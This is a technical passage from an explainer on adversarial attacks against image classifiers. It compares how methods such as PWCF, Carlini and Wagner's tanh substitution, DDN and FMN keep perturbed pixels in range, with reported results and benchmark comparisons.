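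PyGRANSO minimises an exact penalty function, w·(objective) + (total violation). At each iteration it computes how much its next step would reduce the violation. If the reduction is too small compared with what it could achieve by ignoring the objective, it lowers w and recomputes the step, so the attacker doesn't have to guess w. The solver also estimates curvature from past gradients, as L-BFGS-B does, and checks that a step makes real progress before accepting it.

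Each iteration solves smaller optimisation problems that get harder as the number of constraints grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to keep in range. Liang and colleagues combine these constraints into one. They compute how far each value lies outside the range, take the l2 norm of the results, and require it to be zero. For a three-pixel image (1.3, 0.5, −0.4), the violations are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, and the norm is 0.5. This norm is the image's straight-line distance from the box, so the direction that reduces the penalty fastest leads straight to the clipped image.

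Folding adds a kink at the surface of the box, and for most solvers this drawback would outweigh the benefits. On one CIFAR-10 image, PyGRANSO reached an acceptable solution in far fewer iterations and much less time with folding than without it. Liang and colleagues call the combination PWCF, for PyGRANSO with constraint-folding.

PWCF also caps the loss to keep the objective from overwhelming the constraints. It caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive value means the attack has succeeded. It caps cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for CIFAR-10, because above that value the correct class has a probability below one in ten and cannot be the model's prediction.

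### A stopping test, and what it costs

Auto-PGD stops after a fixed number of iterations, even if the loss is still rising. PWCF stops when the total violation and an estimate of stationarity both fall below 0.01, or when it reaches an iteration limit. Stationarity means that no small move would improve the penalised objective to first order. At a kink the gradient never becomes small, so the solver looks for a weighted average of recent gradients that is close to zero. In the exact-penalty example with ρ = 3, the slopes on the two sides of the bound are −1 and 2, which average to zero with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

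If a run hits the iteration limit, the two measures show how far it was from finishing. Passing the test doesn't show that a run found the best solution, because a poor local solution can also pass. A model whose gradients have rounded to zero also passes immediately.

The tolerance also has different effects in different norms. A violation of 0.01 exceeds an l2 budget of 0.5 by 2%. In l∞, where PWCF folds the per-pixel limits in the same way, a single pixel could change by 0.04 under a budget of 0.03, exceeding it by about 33%.

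For fixed-budget problems, PWCF can be about ten times slower than Auto-PGD. Liang and colleagues accept this for evaluation, where they rank reliability above speed, but they don't recommend the method for adversarial training. On minimum-norm problems, PWCF was faster than FAB on average, except for the l∞ norm on CIFAR-10.

### PWCF against Auto-PGD

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstood both attacks with both losses.

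| Dataset, norm and budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1, 12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 0.03 | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, l2, 4.7 | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, l∞, 0.016 | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

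With the margin loss, PWCF stays within about half a point of Auto-PGD and is slightly ahead in l2. With cross-entropy, it fails badly in l∞. The CIFAR-10 model in that row classifies 90.81% of unaltered images correctly. An evaluator who ran only PWCF with cross-entropy would conclude that the attack barely lowers this accuracy, but the true robust accuracy is at most 67.26%.

Liang and colleagues think the cause is scaling. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the attack progresses while the constraint violation does not, so the two terms become unbalanced. The margin loss, by contrast, has a constant slope with respect to the logit difference. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why cross-entropy worked almost as well as the margin loss in l2.

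Adding PWCF to Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 points in the four rows where Auto-PGD alone had left it above zero. The two attacks therefore fail on slightly different images, but the gain is small for roughly ten times the computation.

PWCF did relatively better at finding minimum distances. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, its mean l1 distance was 12.0, compared with 13.9 for FAB. The mean l2 distances were 1.00 and 1.02, and both mean l∞ distances were 0.0298.

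### Distances that have no projection formula

Penalties are most useful when the attacker measures change by something other than the l1, l2 or l∞ norm, because they require only the distance and its gradient. Projection requires a practical way to find the closest feasible point, and nobody has one for most other distances.

Liang and colleagues tried PWCF with the l1.5 and l8 norms, for which they knew of no other attack. They first searched for the minimum distance on 60 CIFAR-10 images, then ran a fixed-budget attack at 0.8 and 1.2 times the distance found for each image. If both steps worked perfectly, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. Robust accuracy was 98.33% and 13% with l1.5, and 93.33% and 1% with l8. The fixed-budget attack clearly failed on the 13%, because the first search had already found an adversarial example well within the budget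 for each of those images.

Perceptual distance, which compares the features that a trained network such as AlexNet computes from two images, is a harder case because the set of images within a given distance has a complicated shape. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi designed a projection-based attack for it, PPGD, and a penalty-based one, LPA. On the ImageNet-100 validation set with the margin loss, PPGD succeeded on 38.5% of images, LPA on 97.0% and PWCF on all of them, and none of the three produced any violations. On a sample of 85 images, PWCF always found adversarial examples at distances much smaller than the limit, so a good attack should have reached 100%.

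None of this requires a penalty for leaving the box, because projecting onto the box is always a simple clip. ALMA clips and still handles perceptual distance. On ImageNet, it reached a median distance of 0.011 with 1,000 iterations, while a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack adapted to the same distance reached 0.021 with about five times as many passes. On CIFAR-10, the adapted attack reached a smaller median distance than ALMA, 0.0047 compared with 0.0060.

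## Optimising a variable that cannot leave the box

A penalty discourages the optimiser from leaving the valid range, while a change of variables makes leaving impossible. Carlini and Wagner give each pixel a new variable w, let the optimiser change w freely, and compute the pixel value from it:

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(w), rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 as w goes from minus infinity to infinity, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. The pixel value is 0.5 (mid-grey) at w = 0, 0.88 at w = 1 and 0.998 at w = 3.

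Because every w gives a valid pixel, the attacker can use any unconstrained optimiser. Only the optimiser changes w, so Adam's running averages always match the path that w has taken. The substitution also replaces a hard clip inside the loss with a smooth function, since the slope of tanh falls gradually towards the bounds and is positive for every finite w. In exact arithmetic, a nearly white pixel therefore keeps some gradient that can darken it.

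### The full l2 attack

For an image x and a target class t, the attack searches for the w that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), where x′ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

Here f is their margin loss, usually with κ = 0. The attack measures distance on x′ because the same step in w changes different pixels by different amounts. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a small c and convert the original image with the inverse formula, w = arctanh(2x − 1).
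2. Compute x′ from w, run the model on it, and find the gradient of the objective with respect to x′.
3. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the slope dx′/dw and pass the result to Adam, which updates w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations, saving the closest image so far that the model puts in class t.
5. Raise c if no image reached class t, lower it otherwise, and start the search again.
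6. After the last round, return the closest saved image.

*EAD* (2017), which extends this attack to the l1 norm, gives the default settings as nine rounds of 1,000 Adam steps, with a step size of 0.01 and c starting at 0.001. Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

Gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum, so the attacker also starts the search from several random images. These come from an l2 ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Some of their pixels can fall outside the valid range, where arctanh is undefined, so the attacker has to clip each image before converting it.

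### Why pixels near black and white move slowly

The derivative of tanh(w) is 1 − tanh²(w), so the slope in step 3 is

dx′/dw = (1 − tanh²(w)) / 2

Since tanh(w) = 2x′ − 1, this equals (1 − (2x′ − 1)²) / 2, which simplifies to

dx′/dw = 2x′(1 − x′)

The slope is largest for a mid-grey pixel and falls to zero at both bounds.

A plain gradient step on w multiplies the pixel's gradient by this slope twice. Let g be the gradient with respect to the pixel value and s the slope. The gradient with respect to w is then sg, so a step of size α changes w by −αsg. If that change is small, the pixel value changes by about s times as much, which is −αs²g.

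| Pixel value x′ | w | Slope s | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.0198 | 0.00039 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

With the same gradient g, a mid-grey pixel moves about 640 times as far in one step as a pixel at 0.99. The lighter pixel's steps grow only slowly as it darkens. With α = 0.1 and g fixed at 1, darkening it from 0.99 to 0.9 takes about 240 steps, while darkening a mid-grey pixel by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.41, takes about four. An attack that optimised the pixel values directly would make either change in one step.

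### Pixels that start exactly black or white

A black pixel has no finite w, because tanh(w) approaches −1 but never reaches it. The conversion in step 1 therefore gives minus infinity, where the slope of tanh is zero, so the pixel can never change.

Implementations avoid this by moving such pixels slightly inside the range. *attack_cw.py*, a Python version of Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack, rescales the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and multiplies them by 0.999999 before applying arctanh. A black pixel then starts at x′ = 0.0000005, or w = −7.25, about one eight-thousandth of an 8-bit step from its original value. The code also measures distances from the shrunk image, so this change doesn't count as distortion. Carlini and Wagner mention the opposite adjustment in a footnote, where they scale tanh by slightly more than ½ so that 0 and 1 both have a finite w. The formula can then give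 values outside the box by the same margin.

Shrinking lets a black pixel move, but the slope there is only about one millionth. With plain gradient descent and the settings above, the pixel would need about five million steps to reach 0.1.

Random starting images help too. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a random image at an l2 distance of 2 from the original typically differs from it by about 0.07 per pixel. About half of the black pixels then start above zero, most of them far enough to have a useful slope, while the rest fall below zero and are clipped back to black.

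### What Adam recovers

Adam's scaling largely cancels the slope in each pixel's gradient, so w moves by roughly α per step whatever the pixel's value. The pixel value then moves by about αs per step, in proportion to the slope s rather than its square. A mid-grey pixel now moves 25 times as far per step as one at 0.99, instead of 640 times. A shrunk black pixel needs a few hundred steps of size 0.01 to reach 0.1, well within 1,000 steps. This probably explains why the attack works on MNIST despite its many black pixels.

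The cancellation fails if the gradient is small compared with the constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In *attack_cw.py* this constant is 10⁻⁷ and the first value of c is 0.01. If the derivative of the margin with respect to a black pixel's value is 1, the gradient in w is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, and Adam's first step is 9% of its full length. The code multiplies c by ten after each failure until it first succeeds, and at c = 1 the first step is 91% of its full length.

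Rounding can also leave a pixel stuck, because in 32-bit arithmetic tanh(w) becomes exactly 1 when w exceeds about 9, and the computed slope is then zero. This slope multiplies the gradients of both the distance and the classification loss, so neither can bring the pixel back. In this respect tanh is worse than a clip inside the loss, where an unclipped distance term still has a gradient for a pixel outside the range. Carlini and Wagner write that their substitution "eliminates the problem of getting stuck in extreme regions", but this holds only while w stays moderate. The code in *attack_cw.py* reduces the risk by recomputing w from the current image between stages of its search, with the same factor of 0.999999, which brings every w back to between −7.25 and 7.25.

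### When the attacker has to estimate the gradient

Small slopes are a bigger problem in a black-box attack, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *ZOO* (2017) estimates each derivative by raising and lowering one variable by 0.0001 and comparing the two losses. On MNIST, the estimates could vanish for pixels close to black or white, so the attack clipped after every step instead of using tanh.

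For a shrunk black pixel, the two images differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so 32-bit arithmetic will usually give the same loss for both. A white-box attack avoids this problem because it computes the gradient directly and then multiplies it by the slope. The result may be as small as 10⁻⁸, but a 32-bit number can store it accurately.

On CIFAR-10, where most pixels are not close to the bounds, *ZOO* converged faster with tanh than with clipping. Tanh's slope here never exceeds 0.5, so it shortens every step. Tanh may still have helped because it never interrupts Adam's momentum, or because shorter steps suited the problem.

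*Lazy Queries Can Reduce Variance in Zeroth-order Optimization* (2022) uses a tanh change of variables for a black-box attack on MNIST because its optimisation method handles only unconstrained problems.

### One tanh for the l∞ ball and the box

In l∞, the ball and the box together allow each pixel a single interval, and tanh can cover that interval instead of the whole range from black to white. Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, write the change to a pixel as

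δ = a + (b − a)(tanh(w) + 1) / 2, where a and b are the lower and upper ends of the interval

For a pixel at 250/255 and a budget of 8/255, w = 0 gives the middle of the interval, which changes the pixel by −1.5/255 instead of leaving it unchanged. For a white pixel, b is zero, so the original value again requires an infinite w. But a fixed-budget attack doesn't have to start from the original image. Liu and Lyu draw each starting w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts most pixels well inside their intervals.

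The step size has to change as well, because moving a pixel from near one end of its interval to near the other takes several units of w, however small ε is. With ε = 0.07 and ten iterations, Liu and Lyu use a step size of 1.0 in w, while the attacks they compare against use 0.007 in pixel values. Images they built on ResNet-50 fooled a second network, DenseNet-121, 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the best of the other attacks. Their attack also mixes regions of transformed images and adapts its step sizes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of tanh.

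*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) mentions a simpler formula, x + ε·tanh(w), as an alternative to projecting onto the l∞ ball. This formula keeps the image inside the ball but not necessarily inside the box, so the pixel at 250/255 could still rise to almost 258/255.

With either formula, the slope also approaches zero at the edges of the ball, where l∞ attacks put most pixels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and found that 70% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε. Tanh never reaches the edge but gets close enough, since w = 3 gives 99.5% of ε with the simpler formula. However, the slope at w = 3 is 1% of its value in the middle, so a pixel that has gone the wrong way returns slowly, whereas a plain sign step moves it off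 the edge immediately.

Carlini and Wagner's own l∞ attack searches for the smallest change, so it has no fixed ball to build into the tanh formula. In *attack_cw.py*, tanh only keeps the image in the box, and a penalty on changes above the threshold τ reduces the distance. The code stops when τ falls to 1/256, about one 8-bit step.

### Sharing one change between many images

An attack from October 2026 adds the change to w instead of to the pixel. *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (2026) looks for a single δ that makes a model misclassify as many CIFAR-10 images of one class as possible. With pixel values from 0 to 1, its formula is

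x′ = (tanh(w + δ) + 1) / 2, with every entry of δ between −1 and 1

Adding a shared change to the pixel values would push some images out of the box, and clipping would then alter the change differently for each image. Adding the change to w instead always gives a valid image.

Unlike an l∞ budget, the limit on δ lets some pixels change more than others. A mid-grey pixel can move by 0.38 in either direction, but a pixel at 0.99 can fall only to 0.93, and pixels that are exactly black or white cannot change. This probably matters little for colour photographs, but most of the image would stay fixed in MNIST digits. All five methods in the experiments use this formula, so the results don't show whether tanh helped.

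A change of variables can use functions other than tanh. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier with a two-channel input, and allows noise common to both channels as well as noise specific to each. A layer in front of the classifier builds this noise from new variables, which the attacker optimises. The layer gives the noise the right structure, but the attack still has to keep each new variable between −1 and 1.

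### Sigmoid and arctan

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) used tanh in *Daedalus*, an attack that floods object detectors with false detections. They named the sigmoid and arctan functions as alternatives, but chose tanh because it generally gives larger gradients, which they expected to speed up convergence.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), differs from the tanh formula only in scale. It equals (tanh(w/2) + 1)/2, so its slope is x′(1 − x′), half that of the tanh formula. Doubling Adam's step size compensates almost exactly.

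Arctan is a worse choice than tanh for pixels near the bounds. If x′ = ½ + arctan(w)/π, the slope is sin²(πx′)/π. This is 0.32 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.0003 at 0.99, about 60 times smaller than with tanh. A black pixel shrunk towards mid-grey by the same factor of 0.999999 would start at w ≈ −640,000, too far out for an optimiser that takes steps of 0.01 to change it noticeably.

### Why tanh does not enforce an l1 or l2 budget

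The substitution limits each pixel separately, whereas an l1 or l2 budget limits all the changes together. Suppose every pixel is mid-grey and the l2 budget is 0.5. Any one pixel may become white, but if two did, the distance would be 0.71, which exceeds the budget. How far one pixel may move depends on the others, so separate intervals for each pixel cannot describe the feasible set.

Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore includes distance in the objective, and c determines how large the change is. Enforcing a budget during the search requires another step. *ARMOR* (2026), which combines several attacks against classifiers of real and fake images, adds an l∞ budget to Carlini and Wagner's attack by projecting the updates. An attacker using tanh with an l2 budget could scale x′ − x down to the budget after each step, which keeps every pixel valid, and then recompute w. But this moves w between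 steps, so Adam's averages no longer match the path of w. The substitution then loses one of its main advantages.

Tanh also works poorly with an l1 penalty on the distance. *EAD* adds the term β‖x′ − x‖₁ to the objective to reduce the l1 distortion. With tanh and Adam, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST reduced the mean l1 distortion only from 22.5 to 22.3. EAD therefore optimises the pixels directly. After each gradient step, it moves every pixel back towards its original value by β, restores that value if the change was no larger than β, and clips the result to the box. With this method, the same increase in β reduced the distortion from 22.6 to 13.6. The comparison changes both the optimiser and how the box is enforced, so tanh may not be the only cause. But the formula for the shrinking step applies only when the optimiser works on the pixel values themselves, so it can't be used with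 tanh.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to keep tanh and still handle norms with kinks. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, splits a problem into two easier ones and gradually forces their solutions to agree. Here one copy of the image, u, accounts for the distance. The other, z = (tanh(w) + 1)/2, has to fool the model and stay in the box. A third variable, s, accumulates the difference between the two copies. For the l2 norm, each round makes three updates:

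u ← (ρ(z − s) + 2x) / (ρ + 2)

w ← the value that minimises c·f(z) + (ρ/2)‖u − z + s‖₂²

s ← s + u − z

Here x is the original image and ρ sets how strongly the method pulls the copies together. With ρ = 2, the first update takes the average of z − s and x. The second update uses Adam and is the only one that involves the tanh formula.

Switching to another norm mainly changes the first update. For l0, which counts how many values differ from the original, the update keeps a proposed change if its square is larger than 2/ρ and sets it to zero otherwise. The problem solved with Adam therefore doesn't include this awkward distance. ADMM doesn't impose a budget either, because c and ρ together determine the size of the change. Zhao and colleagues search over c for l2 and over ρ for l0, and keep both constants fixed for l1 and l∞.

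## Which method finds more adversarial examples, and smaller ones

Each method of keeping pixels in the valid range has a weakness in theory. Clipping after each step leaves the optimizer's momentum out of date, clipping inside the loss creates flat regions, and tanh slows changes to pixels near black and white. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested how much these weaknesses affect results in practice, and their test is still the most direct comparison of the three methods.

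### Seven losses and three box methods

Carlini and Wagner ran targeted l2 attacks on 1,000 MNIST instances, pairing each of seven losses with each of the three box methods. All 21 combinations used Adam, with 20 rounds of search over the constant c and 10,000 steps per round, so for any one loss only the box method changed. They reported results separately for a random target class and, after attacking every wrong class, for the easiest and the hardest.

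With their best loss, f6, which is the margin loss with κ = 0, every attack succeeded. The mean l2 distortions were:

| Target class | Tanh | Clip inside the loss | Clip after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

The clipped objective did worst. Its changes were 12% larger than tanh's for the easiest target, 18% for a random one and 24% for the hardest. The widening gap fits the flat-region explanation, since a larger change pushes more pixels past a bound, where they can get stuck.

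Tanh and clipping after every step produced changes of almost the same size. Clipping's were slightly smaller for random and hard targets, and tanh's were smaller by 0.01 for easy ones. The caption mentions standard deviations, but the table has only means and success rates, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.06 is more than noise. Three other losses also succeeded every time, and clipping gave slightly smaller changes with each of them for random targets. These results give no evidence that tanh reduces distortion compared with clipping, although Carlini and Wagner went on to build their l2 attack on tanh.

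They conclude that the box method matters less with the best losses. That holds for tanh versus clipping, but the clipped objective still did about 20% worse than clipping after every step. Switching from the margin loss to cross-entropy made results worse by a similar amount, 20% to 27% depending on the box method.

The published figures cover only MNIST. Carlini and Wagner left out CIFAR-10 because the seven losses ranked in the same order there, but the three box methods may not have. The differences between them could be smaller on CIFAR-10, because most pixels in a colour photograph start far from pure black or white. The test also gave every method 10,000 steps, which is enough for a pixel to recover after losing a few steps to stale momentum or a few hundred to a shallow tanh slope. A pixel can't recover from these delays within 100 steps.

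### When a weak attack has the smallest mean

The results for the other losses look very different. For random targets, each cell gives the mean distortion and the success rate:

| Loss | Tanh | Clip inside the loss | Clip after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 4.35, 100% | 5.21, 100% | 4.11, 100% |
| f2, margin between probabilities | 3.22, 44% | 8.99, 63% | 15.06, 74% |
| f3, smoothed version of f2 | 3.47, 44% | 9.55, 63% | 15.84, 74% |
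| f4, target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 4.03, 55% | 7.49, 71% | 7.60, 71% |
| f5, logarithm of the target probability | 3.58, 100% | 4.20, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
| f6, margin between logits | 3.47, 100% | 4.11, 100% | 3.41, 100% |
| f7, smoothed version of f6 | 3.53, 100% | 4.14, 100% | 3.43, 100% |

With f2, the mean change from tanh is less than a quarter the size of the mean change from clipping. These means cover only successful attacks, and clipping succeeded on 74% of instances compared with 44% for tanh, so clipping's mean probably includes harder instances.

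Suppose one attack fools the model on two images out of five, with changes of size 2.0 and 3.0. A second attack fools it on the same two images with changes of 1.9 and 2.8, and on the other three with changes of 6, 8 and 9. The second attack is better on every image, but its mean change is 5.5, compared with 2.5 for the first, because its mean includes the three images on which the first attack failed.

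Carlini and Wagner's results show clear signs of this effect. For any one image, the hardest target class needs at least as large a change as the easiest. Yet with f2 and tanh, the mean change was 4.55 for the easiest targets and 2.93 for the hardest. The success rate fell from 80% to 18%, so the second mean covers only the few images that were easy to attack even with the hardest target.

Clipping's higher success rate also doesn't show that it is the better method. The largest possible l2 change to an MNIST digit is 28, which turns an all-black image white, so a mean change of 15.06 is more than half the maximum. Many of these adversarial examples must look nothing like the original digit. A fair comparison would count only successes within a fixed distance, which the table doesn't report.

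Tanh may fail more often with f2 because the loss depends on probabilities, which barely change near the original image. The search needs a very large c, and once the gradient grows, the classification term can push w so far from zero that tanh is nearly flat and the pixel can barely change. Clipping after every step doesn't cause this problem. This explanation is a guess, but an attacker who has to use a poor loss has some reason to avoid tanh.

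### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Newer attacks dropped the search over c, and most of them clip. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced DDN, an l2 attack that changes its distance budget at every step. Starting from the original image with a radius of 1, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy and scale it to length α, whatever its original size. Add it to the current change.
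2. If the current image fools the model, reduce the radius by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the whole change so that its l2 length equals the radius.
4. Clip every pixel to [0,1] and round it to an 8-bit value.

The attack gradually reduces α from 1 to 0.01 and returns the closest adversarial image it has found. The 5% figure comes from the budget, since 100 reductions of 5% bring the radius to about 0.006, or 1.5/255, small enough to find a change of one 8-bit step to a single pixel.

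Clipping a perturbation after rescaling it can leave part of the radius unused, which exact projection avoids. DDN partly compensates for this by increasing the radius at the next step if the clipped perturbation is too small to fool the model.

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The table gives mean l2 distortion for untargeted attacks. The long version of Carlini and Wagner's attack had nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, and the short one had four rounds of 25.

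| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner, long | Carlini and Wagner, short | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 1.738 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 1.581 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

All of these attacks succeeded every time, except DDN with 100 steps, which reached 99.6% on ImageNet, so their means can be compared fairly. DDN's main advantage is speed. On ImageNet, the long version of Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours for the 1,000 images, while DDN with 100 steps took about ten minutes. The short version did worse than DDN on every dataset, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its step size and starting c for each dataset and used the same DDN settings throughout.

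Given enough steps, neither attack is consistently better. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the long version of Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean perturbation size of 0.280 and DDN had 0.287, whereas DDN had the smaller mean in untargeted attacks. On MNIST, the targeted means were 1.948 and 1.951, respectively.

The short version does worse because the best c varies widely between images. On MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. An attack with 100 steps uses many of them on values of c that don't suit the image.

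### Fast Minimum-Norm

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the l0, l1 and l∞ norms. Like DDN, its attack, FMN, adjusts a radius as it goes and clips after every step, but it uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. FMN also shortens the change only when it exceeds the radius, whereas DDN always stretches or shrinks it to fit. Stretching would be a particular problem in l0 and l1, where the search must be free to try different sets of pixels.

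FMN chooses its first radius by estimating the distance to the decision boundary. If the correct class leads by 2 and the gradient of the lead has an l2 length of 4, the boundary is about 0.5 away. After the attack finds an adversarial image, it changes the radius by a small percentage at each step. That percentage shrinks towards zero, so the image settles near the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 images after 1,000 forward passes, meaning 1,000 evaluations of the network. They tried 10 to 16 settings or starting points for each attack and kept the best result for each image. They report medians and count a failure as an infinite distance, which avoids the problem with means over successes. The median l2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

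| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, l∞-trained | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, l2-trained | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-trained | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-trained with extra data | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The only large gap in the table is on the l∞-trained MNIST network, where Carlini and Wagner's attack needed changes of size 4.22, more than three times as large as FMN's. Tanh might be the cause, since it should do worst on MNIST.

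More steps remove most of that gap. Rony and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same network with up to 90,000 steps per image, and the median was 2.11 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.90 for DDN. On most images, the attack was therefore slow rather than permanently stuck. Pixels that change slowly near the bounds could explain this, but so could the search over c. Pintor and colleagues allowed 250 steps for each value of c, so the attack had tried only about four values when they measured it, unless some rounds ended early.

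Tuning also affects the ranking. On the ordinary MNIST network, FMN beat DDN when Pintor and colleagues used separate settings for each image, but DDN beat FMN, 1.47 to 1.61, when they used one setting for the whole dataset.

FMN and PGD both clip. In a comparison on two ImageNet networks, FMN succeeded on 39.8% of images against one network with an l1 budget of 1.0, and PGD succeeded on 30.4%. So attacks with the same basic box method can differ in success rate by more than nine percentage points for other reasons.

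### AttackBench

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the networks, settings and number of steps for the comparison. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests all attacks under the same conditions. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, tested on five CIFAR-10 networks and partly on four ImageNet networks. Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counts the passes itself and keeps the closest adversarial image found during the run, even if the attack's own code returns a worse one.

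The score, called optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall faster and so leaves less area under it. For comparison, the benchmark builds an ideal curve from the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. With A for the area under the attack's own curve and A* for the area under the ideal one,

optimality = (accuracy × ε₀ − A) / (accuracy × ε₀ − A*)

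Here accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly, and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero. If accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ is 2, A* is 0.6 and A is 0.8, the score is 1.0/1.2, or about 83%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the collection did better on any image.

For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark must also search for the smallest budget that works. It doubles or halves the budget until it has bracketed that value, then narrows the interval by bisection. The whole search must fit within the 2,000 passes.

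In l2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD scored highest, with 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. In l∞, two versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. All of these attacks clip or project. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack didn't reach the top five, but its score depends heavily on the implementation. The table shows the optimality, in per cent, of the Foolbox library's version of DDN and five libraries' versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

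| CIFAR-10 network | DDN | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Trained against unseen attacks | 97.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 83.2 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 |

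On the third network, the same published attack scores between 44.8% and 95.2%, depending on the implementation. DDN is within three points of the best version, from CleverHans, but scores about twice as high as the TorchAttacks version, so whether the two attacks look nearly equal depends on the code used. On the network with a certified defence, DDN beats every version by at least 28 points.

Some of the reasons are unrelated to the attack's design. Cinà and colleagues found code for this attack and for FAB that computes the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough. On the third network, the TorchAttacks version used about 460 of its 2,000 passes. Carlini and Wagner's attack also runs for far more than 1,000 steps by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit the limit.

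Other attacks vary just as much between implementations. On CIFAR-10 in l1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with ART's. ART's version restarts the attack five times instead of once and uses up the allowed passes before it can try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in l2, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. The original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to the rescaled margin loss.

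### Why the winner doesn't settle the box question

An attack that clips has beaten one that uses tanh in several of these comparisons. But the attacks differ in almost every other respect as well:

| | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box constraint | tanh | clip after every step | clip after every step |
| Loss | margin | cross-entropy | margin |
| Step | Adam | gradient scaled to a set length | gradient scaled to a set length |
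| Control of distance | distance term in the objective | rescaling to a radius | projection within a radius |
| Search | new round for each c | radius changes at every step | radius changes at every step |

Any of the five rows could explain the difference in results. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient and many reduce the step size over time. They don't include the box constraint in their list of common features. Clipping also doesn't guarantee a good score. AdvLib's l2 version of PGD, which clips, scored 29.4% on the last network in the table above.

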